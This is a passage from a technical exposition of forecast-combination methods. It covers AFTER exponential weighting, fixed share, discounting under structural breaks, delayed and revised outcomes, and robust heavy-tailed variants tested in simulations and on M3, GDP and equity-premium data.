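The forecaster gets the same weights by raising each old weight to the power $\delta$ before the usual update. This makes the old weights more equal. With $\delta=0.905$, weights of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.88 and 0.12 before the update for the next error.

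Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published a different approach, called fixed share, in 1998. It leaves the errors alone and moves some of the weight between candidates. If $u_{i,t}$ is candidate $i$'s weight after an ordinary AFTER update, its next weight is

$$
w_{i,t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,u_{i,t}+\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\,(1-u_{i,t}).
$$

Fixed share takes a fraction $\alpha$ of each candidate's weight and divides it equally among the other candidates. With two candidates and $\alpha=0.01$, neither weight can fall below 0.01. In an earlier example, a single miss of 5 left a candidate with about six millionths of the weight. Fixed share would immediately raise that to 0.01, so the candidate could regain weight much sooner.

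If the variances differ between candidates or change over time, the forecaster can apply a window or a discount factor to the logarithms of the terms in the stepwise formula instead of to the squared errors. Fixed share needs no change in this case.

### The window and the variance work together

Let $G$ be the amount by which B's MSE exceeds A's. Each period adds $G/(2v)$ on average to the log weight ratio. With a window of $R$ errors, its expected value is therefore

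$$
\frac{R\,G}{2v}.
$$

For MSEs of 1.0 and 1.2 and a variance of 1, a window of 24 gives an expected log weight ratio of 2.4 and a weight of 0.92 for A, as in the previous section. A window of 60 raises the log ratio to 6.0 and the weight to 0.998. Only the ratio of the window $R$ to the variance $v$ matters here, so the expected log weight ratio is 1.2 for a window of 12 with a variance of 1, a window of 24 with a variance of 2 and a window of 60 with a variance of 5.

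These three settings are not equally good, because chance affects them differently. Suppose the two candidates are equally accurate, with normal errors of variance $v$ that are independent from one period to the next. Let $c$ be the correlation between the two candidates' errors in the same period. The difference between their squared errors then has variance $4v^2(1-c^2)$. Dividing by $(2v)^2$ and adding up $R$ periods gives the log weight ratio a standard deviation of

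$$
\sqrt{R\,(1-c^2)} .
$$

If the true error variance is $\sigma^2$ and the forecaster uses a different $v$, the standard deviation is $\sigma^2/v$ times as large. For independent errors with a true variance of 1, the three settings have standard deviations of 3.5, 2.4 and 1.5. The longest window gives the steadiest weights because it averages over more errors, and the larger $v$ keeps them from becoming too extreme.

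When all candidates share one fixed variance, changing it never changes which candidate gets the most weight, because it multiplies every log weight ratio by the same number. The window determines how reliable the ranking is, and the variance then determines how much weight the top candidate gets. A forecaster who finds the weights too extreme should therefore raise the variance before shortening the window, unless the candidates' relative accuracy is changing.

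### How often chance decides the weights

With 24 errors and no correlation, the standard deviation is 4.9. This is almost the same as in the earlier example of 25 periods, where one of two equally good candidates had more than 90% of the weight about two times in three. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation is 2.1, and one candidate has more than 90% of the weight about three times in ten.

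Correlation also reduces the harm from uneven weights. If the errors are independent and both variances are 1, equal weights give a combined MSE of 0.50. Random variation in the AFTER weights over a window of 24 errors raises it to about 0.85. At a correlation of 0.9, the combined MSE rises only from 0.95 to 0.97, because the two forecasts are nearly interchangeable.

When one candidate is better than the other, high correlation between their errors makes the better candidate easier to identify, because most of the error comes from shocks that affect both forecasts and largely cancel in the comparison. With MSEs of 1.0 and 1.2, the worse candidate has the lower total squared error after 24 periods about one time in three if the errors are independent, and about one time in six if their correlation is 0.9.

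### When the better forecast becomes the worse one

Suppose forecast A has had a lower MSE than forecast B for 100 periods, and then B becomes better by the same amount. With the full history, A's expected lead shrinks as fast as it grew, so B needs another 100 periods to catch up. With a lookback window of $R$ periods, B catches up after $R/2$ periods, when half the errors in the window come from after the change.

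With a discount factor $\delta$, the new evidence offsets the old lead $m$ periods after the change, where $\delta^m=1/2$. For $\delta=0.905$, this takes about 7 periods. The table compares these recovery times with the reliability of the ranking for independent errors and a variance of 1.

| Errors that count | Expected log weight ratio, MSEs 1.0 and 1.2 | Chance that the worse candidate leads | Periods to recover from a reversal |
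|---|---|---|---|
| Full history of 100 | 10.0 | 18% | 100 |
| Last 60 | 6.0 | 24% | 30 |
| Last 24 | 2.4 | 33% | 12 |
| All, discounted by 0.905 | 1.05 | 34% | 7 |

The discount factor of 0.905 compares well with the short window, since it ranks the candidates as reliably as a window of 20, which would need 10 periods to recover. After 20 periods, however, a window of 20 has dropped all the old errors, while the discounted log weight ratio has reached only 73% of its new long-run value. Discounting also makes the weights less extreme than a window of 20 does, because the discounted errors count as only 10.5 full errors in total. A forecaster can offset this by roughly halving the variance.

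Fixed share recovers fastest when the MSE gap is large, which is also when a slow response would add the most error to the combined forecast. With two candidates, $\alpha=0.01$ and a variance of 1, B's weight overtakes A's after 18 periods if the gap is 0.2, after 7 if it is 1 and after 3 if it is 3. These figures assume that every period's difference in squared error equals its average.

### A guarantee against a changing best candidate

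Yang's theorems compare the combination with one candidate over the whole record. Fixed share allows a comparison with a sequence of candidates, such as A for the first 50 periods and B for the next 50. In Bayesian terms, the rule assumes that the correct candidate changes with probability $\alpha$ each period and that every other candidate is equally likely to replace it. The cancellation behind Yang's bound still works, but the starting weight of one candidate gives way to the prior probability of a whole sequence. For a sequence with $m$ switches over $n$ periods, the extra logarithmic loss is at most

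$$
\ln N+m\ln\frac{N-1}{\alpha}+(n-1-m)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}.
$$

With two candidates, 100 periods and $\alpha=0.01$, the limit for fixed share is 6.3 for a sequence with one switch. Suppose the MSE gap is 1, the variance is 1 and the better candidate changes halfway. Again ignoring chance, AFTER with the full history has a logarithmic loss 25 higher than the sequence that switches at the right time. If the best candidate never changes, the limit is 1.7 for fixed share and 0.7 for ordinary AFTER. Fixed share can therefore greatly reduce the loss when conditions change, while adding little when they are stable.

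The forecaster still has to choose $\alpha$. A value of 0.01 suits about one change every 100 periods. If changes are much rarer, the rule keeps giving poor candidates more weight than necessary.

### Zhao's simulations of structural breaks

Zhao tested AFTER on simulated forecasters whose accuracy he controlled. Each forecast error was the sum of a shock common to all forecasters, the forecaster's own bias and the forecaster's own random error. The common shock had variance 1. He used 5 or 30 forecasters and 300 periods, and began combining forecasts in period 61. For each experiment, he drew 1,000 sets of biases and variances and simulated each set 200 times.

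His window of 24 or 60 errors applies only to AFTER's variance estimates, and all past errors still count towards its weights. He compared AFTER with Bates and Granger's inverse-MSE weights, which use only the errors in the window. The table gives the MSE of each combination divided by that of the simple average, for a window of 24.

| Experiment | AFTER, 5 forecasters | AFTER, 30 | Inverse MSE, 5 | Inverse MSE, 30 |
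|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biases between 1 and 2, no break | 0.974 | 0.913 | 0.964 | 0.949 |
| Same, one break | 1.065 | 1.002 | 0.966 | 0.952 |
| Variances between 0.1 and 2.5, one break | 1.412 | 1.377 | 0.971 | 0.993 |
| Same, three breaks | 1.561 | 1.638 | 0.976 | 0.994 |
| Variances between 0.1 and 6.5, one break | 1.776 | 1.884 | 0.912 | 0.971 |
| Same, three breaks | 2.088 | 2.557 | 0.930 | 0.976 |
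| Good and poor forecasters gradually change places | 2.146 | 2.779 | 1.011 | 1.004 |

At each break, Zhao drew new biases or variances from the same range, so some forecasters changed very little, and a break was usually milder than the complete reversal in the earlier example. Even so, one break in the biases removed AFTER's advantage over the simple average.

Averages over the whole simulation don't show how slowly AFTER recovered. Zhao tracked a version of AFTER designed to resist outliers in the experiment with 30 forecasters and one break in the biases. The ratio of its MSE to that of the simple average rose by more than 30% after the break in period 181. At the end of the simulation, 120 periods later, the ratio was still 10% above its earlier level. This roughly matches the reversal calculation, since AFTER had accumulated 120 periods of evidence before the break. For inverse-MSE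 weights, the increase was only 4% and had disappeared by the end.

With three breaks, AFTER's losses accumulated, because each new break came before the weights had recovered from the previous one. Gradual change was just as difficult. When Zhao kept the good and poor forecasters in separate groups, AFTER did almost as badly (a ratio of 2.098) as when the groups changed places (2.661). Individual rankings could still reverse within each group.

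Slow recovery is only part of the reason for these results, because AFTER also concentrates the weight on a few forecasters and loses the benefit of averaging. In Zhao's experiment with 30 equally accurate forecasters and no breaks, AFTER's MSE could be 5 to 10 times that of the simple average. Inverse-MSE weights stay much closer to equal, so their better performance after breaks comes partly from averaging and not only from dropping old errors.

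Zhao also tested an algorithm by Sancetta that gives every forecaster at least half of an equal share of the weight. In the most difficult experiment with three breaks and 5 forecasters, the slower of two versions had an MSE 0.968 times that of the simple average, compared with 2.088 times for AFTER. With 30 forecasters, the ratios were 1.035 and 2.557. The minimum weight probably helped, as it does in fixed share, but Sancetta's algorithm also learns more slowly as the record grows.

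### Resetting the weights

Zhao concluded that AFTER needs occasional resets to equal weights, either on a schedule or after an apparent break. He also noticed that resets might help even without breaks. In the stable experiment with large biases and 30 forecasters, AFTER's relative MSE rose by 3% to 5% as the record grew, probably because the weights became more concentrated.

With ten candidates and a reset every 24 periods, the penalty in Yang's bound for finding the best candidate is $\ln(10)/24=0.096$ per period, compared with 0.023 over an uninterrupted record of 100 periods. In return, the bound compares the combined forecast with the best candidate in each 24-period block. A break does little harm if it comes just after a reset or just before the next one. The worst case is a complete reversal halfway through a block, after which the old leader would on average stay ahead for the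 remaining 12 periods.

The simulations used standard AFTER, so they do not measure how much resets help. Zhao used resets when combining forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economic forecasts. The forecasts covered output growth, unemployment and two measures of inflation in two separate periods, 1968 to 1990 and from 2000 onwards. He put forecasters with similar records into five groups, averaged the forecasts within each group and then combined the averages. He reset the weights every five years and evaluated forecasters over the last five years.

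AFTER had a lower MSE than the simple average of the groups in all seven comparisons for one quarter ahead. The ratio of AFTER's MSE to that of the simple average ranged from 0.579 for consumer price inflation to 0.982 for output growth in the later period. For two to four quarters ahead, AFTER was better in only 8 of 21 comparisons. Combining individual forecasters without grouping them raised the MSE by 9.1% on average across the methods Zhao tested. He did not report results for a version without resets, so we cannot tell how much the resets contributed.

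Some online learning algorithms also restart, but for a different reason. *From Many Models, One* describes a version of exponential weighting that restarts in periods 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The restarts let the forecaster choose a suitable learning rate without knowing how long the record will be. They offer little protection against late breaks, because the next restart after period 128 is in period 256.

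### Discounted errors in Singapore's GDP nowcasts

A nowcast estimates the current value of something, such as this quarter's economic growth, before the official figure is available. *Opening the Black Box*, Luca Attolico's doctoral thesis, combined six models' nowcasts of Singapore's GDP growth from early 2017 to mid-2023. It describes two versions of the exponential weights. One uses an undiscounted sum of squared errors. The other uses absolute errors and the discounted sum

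$$
L_{i,t}=\sum_{r=1}^{t}\exp\!\big(-\eta\,(t-r)\big)\,|e_{i,r}|,\qquad w_{i,t}\;\propto\;\exp(-\eta L_{i,t}).
$$

Here the same number $\eta$ serves as the learning rate and determines the discount factor, $\exp(-\eta)$. If one model's average absolute error is larger than another's by $g$, the log weight ratio settles on average at

$$
\frac{\eta}{1-\exp(-\eta)}\;g .
$$

This is $1.05g$ for $\eta=0.1$ and $1.58g$ for $\eta=1$. Raising $\eta$ tenfold therefore makes the long-run weights only moderately more uneven. But it cuts the time an error takes to lose half its influence from about seven quarters to less than one, so in this version $\eta$ mainly controls how much history counts.

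In some runs, the thesis's second layer combines the forecasts from several values of $\eta$ according to their past errors. With discounted errors, each value of $\eta$ has its own length of memory, so the second layer also adjusts how much history the combined forecast uses. The forecaster still has to choose a learning rate for the second layer.

The exponential weights changed abruptly during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the first quarter of 2020, a neural network had a weight of 0.49 and LASSO, a linear model, had 0.34. Both weights were zero to three decimal places in the second quarter. In the third quarter, the weight of principal component regression, which condenses many economic indicators into a few, rose from 0.03 to 0.99. In the fourth quarter it fell to 0.57, and the other five models had between 0.084 and 0.087 each. A single discount factor is unlikely to make five unequal weights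 so similar in one quarter. A second layer could, by averaging a very uneven set of weights with a nearly equal one.

Weights based on the inverse of each model's root MSE over the whole record changed less. The neural network's weight fell from 0.20 to 0.07 in the second quarter of 2020, and no model's weight exceeded 0.26 from that quarter on.

In the thesis's statistical tests, exponential weighting lowered the average squared error by 26.3 relative to a random walk, and the simple average lowered it by 25.6. The comparison may be flawed because the formula for a quarter's weights, as written, includes that quarter's own error, and the weights listed for the first quarter are already unequal. If the nowcasts used those weights, they relied on outcomes a forecaster would not yet have known. This would matter most in 2020, when the errors were largest.

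### When a long record works well

In *From Many Models, One*, methods that used the full history did much better than a rolling window. The paper combined 1,000 forecasts of US GDP growth for each of the 48 quarters from 2008 to 2019. The forecasts came from echo state networks, which are neural networks where the internal connections are random and only the final layer is fitted to data. The networks did not change during the test, so a poor network was likely to remain poor.

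In the most varied set of networks built on the best design, the simple average had an MSE 0.832 times that of a constant forecast equal to past average growth. The ratio was 0.802 for inverse-MSE weights with a rolling window, 0.630 for exponential weights with the full history and a constant learning rate, and 0.465 for choosing the network with the lowest total error so far. When the networks differed only in their random connections, the ratios were closer together, at 0.730, 0.727, 0.688 and 0.587 respectively.

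*From Many Models, One* calls the choice of window length the main practical difficulty with rolling weights. But these results do not isolate the effect of the window, because inverse-MSE weights would stay fairly equal over any reasonably long record. A direct test would compare exponential weights computed from all past errors with those computed from only recent errors.

The study's theory also assumes that each candidate's expected loss stays constant and that one candidate is best. Under these assumptions, the expected total loss from exponential weights with a gradually falling learning rate exceeds the best candidate's by at most an amount that does not grow with time. This limit can be very loose in practice. With 1,000 candidates, independent periods, losses between 0 and 1 and a gap of 0.1 between the expected losses of the two best candidates, it is about 595, although the total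 loss over 48 quarters cannot exceed 48.

### Late and revised outcomes

So far, we have assumed that each error is known before the next forecast is made. But the error of a 12-month-ahead forecast is known only after a year. If outcomes arrive $H$ periods late, every recovery time in the reversal example grows by $H$, no matter how short the memory is. For $H=12$, recovery takes 24 periods instead of 12 with a window of 24, and 19 instead of 7 with the discount factor of 0.905.

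In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied weighting under such delays. They combined an existing forecast with two corrected versions of it, one with a fixed correction and one with a continually updated correction. They used the ordinary exponential update with the full history, but counted each forecast's error only after its whole horizon had passed. Their learning rate corresponds to a variance of five times the existing forecast's MSE on earlier data.

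The starting weights matter more when outcomes arrive late. One test on exchange rates, with a horizon of 96 steps, combined the original forecast with the learning correction alone and gave them equal starting weights. The corrected forecast had an MSE 65% higher than the original's, but it kept half the weight until the first errors became available. The combination finished with an MSE 5.8% above the original's. Kim and colleagues avoided this loss by first running the same update on earlier data and starting from the resulting weights.

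This solution needs enough earlier data. With a different original model and a horizon of 192 steps, only 120 forecasts were available for fitting the learning correction. In four of five runs, the corrected forecast received more than 96% of the starting weight based on the earlier data, and the combination's MSE averaged 23% above the original's. The update reduced this excessive weight once errors arrived, but most of the added error had already occurred by then.

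Delay can also make a candidate's record of errors out of date, because the model may change substantially while the forecaster waits for outcomes. When Kim and colleagues added a fast-learning fourth candidate, their worst result on one group of datasets went from a 0.30% improvement to a 1.22% deterioration. Slowing that candidate's learning tenfold removed the harm, although they chose the slower rate after seeing the test results.

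They also replaced the ordinary update with fixed share. When $\alpha$ was one divided by the length of the record, the average results of the two methods differed by only 0.05 percentage points. With $\alpha=0.01$, fixed share was 1.41 points worse, partly because the high variance makes each update small. If one of two candidates has an MSE 10% lower than the other's, each update adds only about 0.01 to the log weight ratio. Fixed share with $\alpha=0.01$ then holds the better candidate's weight at about 0.62 on average, however long the record becomes. A sharing rate that works with a variance of 1 can therefore be much too high with a larger variance.

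Outcomes may also change after publication. European electricity operators publish a provisional figure for demand within an hour and a settled figure up to three months later. If a revision raises an outcome by $b$, it adds $b$ to every candidate's error. Since the weights sum to one, it also adds $b$ to the combined error, whatever the weights are. The revision can still change the ranking. Two candidates with provisional errors of 1 and −1 are tied because their errors are equal in size, but raising the outcome by 1 changes the errors to 2 and 0.

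Kim and colleagues tested this with operators' day-ahead demand forecasts in seven European zones. The combination, trained on provisional figures, improved on the operator's forecast in all seven zones when they measured accuracy against those figures, but in only four when they used the settled figures. In Italy, where the average revision was 9.4%, switching to the settled figures turned a 10% reduction in MSE into a 6% increase.

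Learning from the settled figures with a 30-day delay restored the improvement in every zone and reduced the MSE in Italy by 50%. The corrections also learned from the settled figures, so weighting alone does not explain the gain. Waiting for them gave better results than learning from provisional figures in six of the seven zones. The exception was Hungary, where revisions averaged only 0.6% and the provisional figures were accurate enough to use immediately.

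## What if errors contain outliers or have heavy tails?

AFTER usually scores forecasts with the normal density, under which errors larger than five standard deviations occur about once in 1.7 million periods. Such errors are more common in economics. Cheng and colleagues cite work that models exchange rates and US GDP with heavy-tailed distributions, which make extreme values more likely than the normal distribution does.

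Two other densities allow for heavier tails. The double-exponential density falls exponentially with the absolute error instead of the squared error. With the same variance, an error beyond five standard deviations occurs about once in 1,200 periods. Student's t density has an extra setting, the degrees of freedom, that controls how heavy its tails are. With three degrees of freedom, such an error occurs about once in 310 periods. With many degrees of freedom, the t density is almost normal.

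### How much one large error counts

For an error of $e$, the two densities are

$$
\frac{1}{2d}\exp\!\left(-\frac{|e|}{d}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{c_\nu}{s}\left(1+\frac{e^2}{\nu s^2}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2},
$$

where $d$ is the mean absolute error, $s$ is the scale of the t density, $\nu$ is its degrees of freedom and $c_\nu$ is a constant that depends only on $\nu$.

Suppose a candidate's errors have usually been normal with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean absolute error is then 0.798 and their median absolute error is 0.6745. The t density has the same median absolute error if its scale is 0.882 for three degrees of freedom, or 0.6745 for one. Compared with a perfect forecast, an error of five standard deviations lowers the logarithm of the candidate's weight, before rescaling, by

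- $5^2/2=12.5$ under the normal density
- $5/0.798=6.27$ under the double-exponential density
- $2\ln\!\big(1+25/(3\times0.882^2)\big)=4.92$ under the t density with three degrees of freedom
- $\ln\!\big(1+25/0.6745^2\big)=4.02$ under the t density with one degree of freedom.

If this candidate and a rival with the same scale start with equal weights and the rival's forecast is perfect, the candidate's weight falls to 0.000004 under the normal density, 0.002 under the double-exponential density, and 0.007 or 0.018 under the t densities. The next table gives the loss of log weight for other errors.

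| Error, in standard deviations | Normal | Double-exponential | t, 3 degrees of freedom | t, 1 degree of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.71 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 6.27 | 4.92 | 4.02 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 12.53 | 7.56 | 5.40 |

The heavier-tailed densities penalize an ordinary error of 1 more than the normal density does. The weights therefore depend more on everyday accuracy and less on rare large errors.

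This matters most when a shock affects every candidate's error. Suppose A would have had an error of 0 and B an error of 1, but a shock raises the outcome by 10, so the errors become 10 and 11. Under the normal density, the shock raises A's gain in the log weight ratio from 0.5 to 10.5. Under the double-exponential density, the gain is 1.25 with or without the shock. Under the t densities, the shock reduces the gain to 0.37 with three degrees of freedom and 0.19 with one.

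An outlier also distorts the scale estimate. If nine errors have size 1 and the tenth has size 20, the root mean squared error is 6.4, the mean absolute error is 2.9 and the median absolute error is still 1. Ordinary AFTER would then adjust its weights very slowly in response to later errors of normal size, because it would divide their squares by a variance of about 41.

### Absolute errors instead of squared ones

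The first robust versions of AFTER come from Wei and Yang (2012), in *Robust forecast combinations*. L1-AFTER uses the double-exponential density and gives candidate $i$ the weight

$$
w_{i,t}\;\propto\;\pi_i\prod_{r=t_0}^{t-1}\frac{1}{d_{i,r}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{|e_{i,r}|}{d_{i,r}}\right),
$$

where $d_{i,r}$ is the average of the candidate's absolute errors before period $r$. A second version uses the Huber loss, which equals the squared error up to a threshold and then grows in a straight line. With a threshold of 1, an error of 5 has a loss of 9 instead of 25, so with a variance of 1 it lowers the log weight by 4.5. In simulations and data examples, Wei and Yang found that the robust versions beat ordinary AFTER when outliers were likely and did about as well when there were none.

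However, the candidate with the lowest mean absolute error may not have the lowest MSE. Suppose A always misses by 1, while B misses by 0.5 in 19 of every 20 periods and by 6 in the other. B has the lower mean absolute error (0.775 against 1), but its MSE is about twice A's. If each candidate's scale estimate is accurate, L1-AFTER raises B's weight relative to A's by a factor of about 160 every 20 periods, while ordinary AFTER raises A's weight relative to B's by a factor of about 1,200.

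If B has most of the weight, its occasional miss of 6 becomes a large miss in the combined forecast. Robust weighting often improves average accuracy when the noise has heavy tails, but it can also make such large misses more frequent. Cheng and Yang (2015), in *Forecast combination with outlier protection*, thought others had overlooked this problem.

### An extra penalty for large misses

Cheng and Yang's remedy is a loss function that mixes absolute error, squared error and an extra penalty for large misses. Cheng (2014), in *Forecast combination for outlier protection and forecast combination under heavy tailed errors*, had already proposed this loss alongside two methods for heavy-tailed errors. With the settings that Zhao took from Cheng and Yang for his simulations, the loss is

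$$
L(e)=|e|+\frac{e^2}{2}+2P(e),
$$

where $P(e)$ is 0 for errors up to 3 in size, rises smoothly between 3 and 4, and is 1 for anything larger. The weight update replaces the squared error with $L(e)$ and the variance with the average of the candidate's past losses.

For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the average loss is 1.30. An error of 5 has a loss of 19.5, so it lowers the log weight by $19.5/2.6=7.5$, which is between the results for the normal and double-exponential densities. In the example with A and B, the mixed loss increases A's weight relative to B's by a factor of about 10 every 20 periods. Most of this increase comes from the squared-error term, since the factor would still be about 6 without the extra penalty. As with a fixed variance, the limits of 3 and 4 depend on the units of measurement.

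Zhao tested this version on forecasters who occasionally produced outliers. Each forecaster's own error had constant variance, but in one period out of twenty, on average, it was between two and four standard deviations. With five forecasters, the outlier-protected version had an MSE 1.413 times that of the simple average, compared with 1.429 for ordinary AFTER. When only the poor forecasters produced outliers, the ratios were 1.095 and 1.103. In both cases the new loss reduced AFTER's MSE by about 1%, far too little to match the simple average.

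This was a mild test, because normal errors exceed two standard deviations about 5% of the time. Zhao also reports only MSE, so his results don't show whether the method achieved its main purpose of reducing the number of large misses. In his 28 comparisons using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the method had a lower MSE than ordinary AFTER in 16 and a higher MSE in 12.

### Student's t with several degrees of freedom

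Even the double-exponential density can be too light-tailed for some series. Cheng and colleagues therefore developed t-AFTER, which uses Student's t density and tries several values for the degrees of freedom:

1. Choose a small pool of values. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with a wide pool such as 1, 3, 5, 8, 12, 15, 20 and 30, or using only 1 and 3 when the tails are clearly heavy.
2. For every candidate and every value in the pool, estimate the scale from past errors. In their experiments, the estimate is the median absolute error divided by the median absolute value of a standard t variable with those degrees of freedom.
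3. Keep a separate running product of densities for every pair of candidate and value.
4. Add up each candidate's products, then divide by the total for all candidates to get its weight.

One could instead estimate the scale and the degrees of freedom together by maximum likelihood, choosing the pair that makes the past errors most probable. Cheng and colleagues cite two studies of regression in which this fails because the likelihood can rise without limit as the scale approaches zero.

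For example, suppose that two of ten errors are exactly zero because of rounding. As $s$ shrinks, the density at each zero error grows like $1/s$, while the density at each of the other eight shrinks like $s^\nu$. The likelihood therefore behaves like $s^{8\nu-2}$, which grows without limit if $\nu$ is below 0.25. The best "fit" is then a spike at zero that fits the other eight errors poorly, and AFTER could give the candidate nearly all the weight because of it. If $\nu$ is fixed at 1 or more, the likelihood can grow without limit only when at least half of the errors are exactly zero.

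Trying $K$ values adds only $\ln K$ to the total penalty in Yang's bound. If none of the values is right, there is a further penalty that depends on how far the nearest one is from the true value and does not shrink as the record grows.

t-AFTER is best suited to outliers in the outcome, which every candidate misses. It does not solve the problem of a candidate that occasionally makes large errors the others do not make. In the example with A and B, a t density with three degrees of freedom favours B by a factor of about 1,800 every 20 periods, more than L1-AFTER does.

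### Adding up the densities

A forecaster rarely knows how heavy the tails are, especially from a short record. For this situation, Cheng and colleagues proposed g-AFTER, which computes each candidate's running product under the normal, double-exponential and t densities and adds them:

$$
w_{i,t}\;\propto\;l^{\,\text{normal}}_{i,t}+c_1\,l^{\,\text{double-exp}}_{i,t}+c_2\,l^{\,t}_{i,t}.
$$

Here each $l$ is a running product that includes the starting weight, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the initial importance of the heavier-tailed densities. Cheng and colleagues used $c_1=1$ and $c_2=2$, with 1 and 3 degrees of freedom in the t part, so all four densities started with equal weight. Not knowing which density is right adds $\ln 4=1.4$ to the total penalty, or 0.014 per period over 100 periods.

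The sum adapts because the best-fitting density soon dominates it. If the errors are normal and the scales are accurate, then within 100 periods the normal product is typically more than 100 times as large as either the double-exponential product or the t product with three degrees of freedom. But a single error of five standard deviations raises the t product about 2,000-fold relative to the normal product, which cancels the lead that the normal product gains over about 160 ordinary periods.

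The theory does not fully cover the method as Cheng and colleagues used it. Their theorem for g-AFTER with t-distributed errors requires the true degrees of freedom and every value in the pool to be above 2, because a t distribution has no finite variance otherwise, but they used a pool of 1 and 3.

### Simulations with heavy-tailed noise

Cheng and colleagues first tested the methods on linear regressions. The outcome depended on the first 3, 5 or 10 of a list of predictors whose correlation with one another was 0.8. The 5, 9 or 19 candidates were nested models using the first predictor, the first two, and so on. They began forecasting after 90 observations, and the combinations started five forecasts later. The experiment used 200 random draws of the coefficients, with 200 samples of 125 observations for each draw.

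They measured accuracy by the average squared gap between the forecast and the conditional mean over the last 20 periods, which excludes unavoidable noise. The table shows each method's result divided by that of L1-AFTER, for five candidates and a noise variance of 1.

| Method | t noise, 3 degrees of freedom | Double-exponential noise | t noise, 10 degrees of freedom | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
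| Ordinary AFTER | 1.302 | 1.116 | 0.983 | 0.926 |
| t-AFTER | 0.943 | 0.983 | 0.941 | 0.932 |
| g-AFTER | 0.944 | 0.974 | 0.940 | 0.926 |

With the heaviest tails, g-AFTER's squared gap was about 27% smaller than ordinary AFTER's. This advantage was smaller in harder problems, at about 7% when the noise variance was 9 and 19% with 19 candidates and a noise variance of 1. With normal noise, the two methods had equal gaps. g-AFTER beat L1-AFTER even when the noise was double-exponential, as L1-AFTER assumes.

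The second experiment used autoregressions. The true model used one to five past values, with the number chosen at random, and the five candidates used one to five. There were again 200 draws of the true model with 200 samples each. The comparison now included methods from outside the AFTER family, and one type of noise was log-normal, which is heavily skewed. The next table again divides each squared gap by that of L1-AFTER. The normal and t noise have a variance of 1, and the log-normal noise has a scale parameter of 1.

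| Method | Normal noise | t noise, 3 degrees of freedom | Log-normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AFTER | 0.941 | 1.058 | 1.051 |
| t-AFTER | 0.954 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| g-AFTER | 0.948 | 0.950 | 0.926 |
| Simple average | 2.892 | 2.047 | 1.730 |
| Median of the candidates | 1.681 | 1.692 | 1.370 |
| Bates and Granger | 1.441 | 1.369 | 1.278 |
| Regression, weights non-negative and summing to one | 1.036 | 1.014 | 0.974 |
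| Regression, no restrictions | 7.956 | 95.280 | 174.000 |

g-AFTER was 5% to 9% better than the restricted regression, its closest rival from outside the AFTER family. Unrestricted regression did extremely badly because it had to estimate its weights from very few forecasts, and a few outliers could make them wildly wrong.

The large difference between AFTER and the simple average is partly due to the design. At least one candidate always had the correct form, which suited combining for adaptation. Leaving out the noise also makes the differences look larger than they would to a forecaster. With a noise variance of 1, doubling the squared gap from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the MSE by only about 9%, from 1.1 to 1.2.

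### The M3-competition series

Cheng and colleagues then used data from the M3-competition, a forecasting contest with 3,003 business and economic series and results published in 2000. They kept the 1,428 series for which each of 24 methods had supplied 18 forecasts. They began combining after the first six forecasts and computed each combination's MSE over the last nine. The table gives each MSE divided by that of the simple average.

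| Method | Mean ratio | Median ratio | Middle half of the series | Worst series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the candidates | 1.050 | 1.022 | 0.910 to 1.143 | 5.3 |
| Average without the highest and lowest | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.974 to 1.023 | 2.4 |
| Bates and Granger | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.596 to 0.973 | 5.2 |
| Same, errors discounted by 0.7 | 0.757 | 0.793 | 0.503 to 0.956 | 43.2 |
| Ordinary AFTER | 0.697 | 0.639 | 0.309 to 0.979 | 13.3 |
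| L1-AFTER | 0.708 | 0.649 | 0.307 to 0.994 | 11.5 |
| t-AFTER | 0.708 | 0.646 | 0.312 to 1.003 | 8.6 |
| g-AFTER | 0.696 | 0.645 | 0.308 to 0.987 | 7.7 |

On a typical series, every version of AFTER had an MSE about 35% below the simple average's. In the best cases, AFTER's MSE was a thousandth of the simple average's, because some candidates were consistently very inaccurate and AFTER gave them almost no weight. But on about a quarter of the series, AFTER was at best slightly better than the simple average, and on the worst series, ordinary AFTER's MSE was 13 times as high. The robust densities hardly changed average accuracy but helped in the worst cases. The MSE of g-AFTER was at most 7.7 times the simple average's.

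The set-up probably favoured methods that learn from past errors. Each method forecast the next 18 months all at once, so a method that started with the wrong trend would tend to stay wrong. This made its early errors an unusually good guide to its later ones. In practice, a forecaster who had seen the first nine outcomes would also get new forecasts.

To find series with heavy tails, Cheng and colleagues fitted a regression with monthly effects and five past values to each series' earlier data. They selected the 199 series where the kurtosis of the regression's errors, a measure of how heavy the tails are, was above 3. On these series, the simple average's MSE was a median of 2.26 times g-AFTER's and a mean of 7.7 times. For Bates and Granger weights with a discount factor of 0.7, the median was 1.26 times and the mean 1.54 times. g-AFTER still did much worse in some cases, and on one series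 its MSE was 7.6 times the simple average's.

Cheng and colleagues left the other AFTER versions out of this comparison because they considered the simulations sufficient. The M3 results are therefore good evidence for AFTER over the simple average, but they do not show that the heavier-tailed densities improve on ordinary AFTER for heavy-tailed series.

### Forecasting the equity premium

Stock returns are a natural test for robust weights because crashes and rallies produce large errors in nearly every model. In *Robust Forecast Combination for Elusive Return Predictability*, Yin and Procasky combined 14 forecasts of the monthly US equity premium, the return on shares minus the return on Treasury bills. Each forecast came from a regression on a single predictor, such as inflation or the dividend-price ratio. They argued that outliers can be a sign of model instability, and that using squared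 errors reduces an otherwise good model's weight too much because of a few outliers. They computed Wei and Yang's absolute-error and Huber weights from the last ten years of errors.

The next table covers 1957 to 2017 and gives the percentage reduction in MSE relative to forecasting a constant premium. The last column gives the investor's annual gain, in percentage points of risk-adjusted return, from using the forecasts to divide money between shares and Treasury bills.

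| Weights | All months | Expansions | Recessions | Investor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 3.10 | 2.32 | 5.09 | 3.19 |
| Huber | 3.08 | 1.44 | 7.21 | 2.28 |
| Ordinary AFTER | 2.87 | 2.18 | 4.63 | 2.91 |
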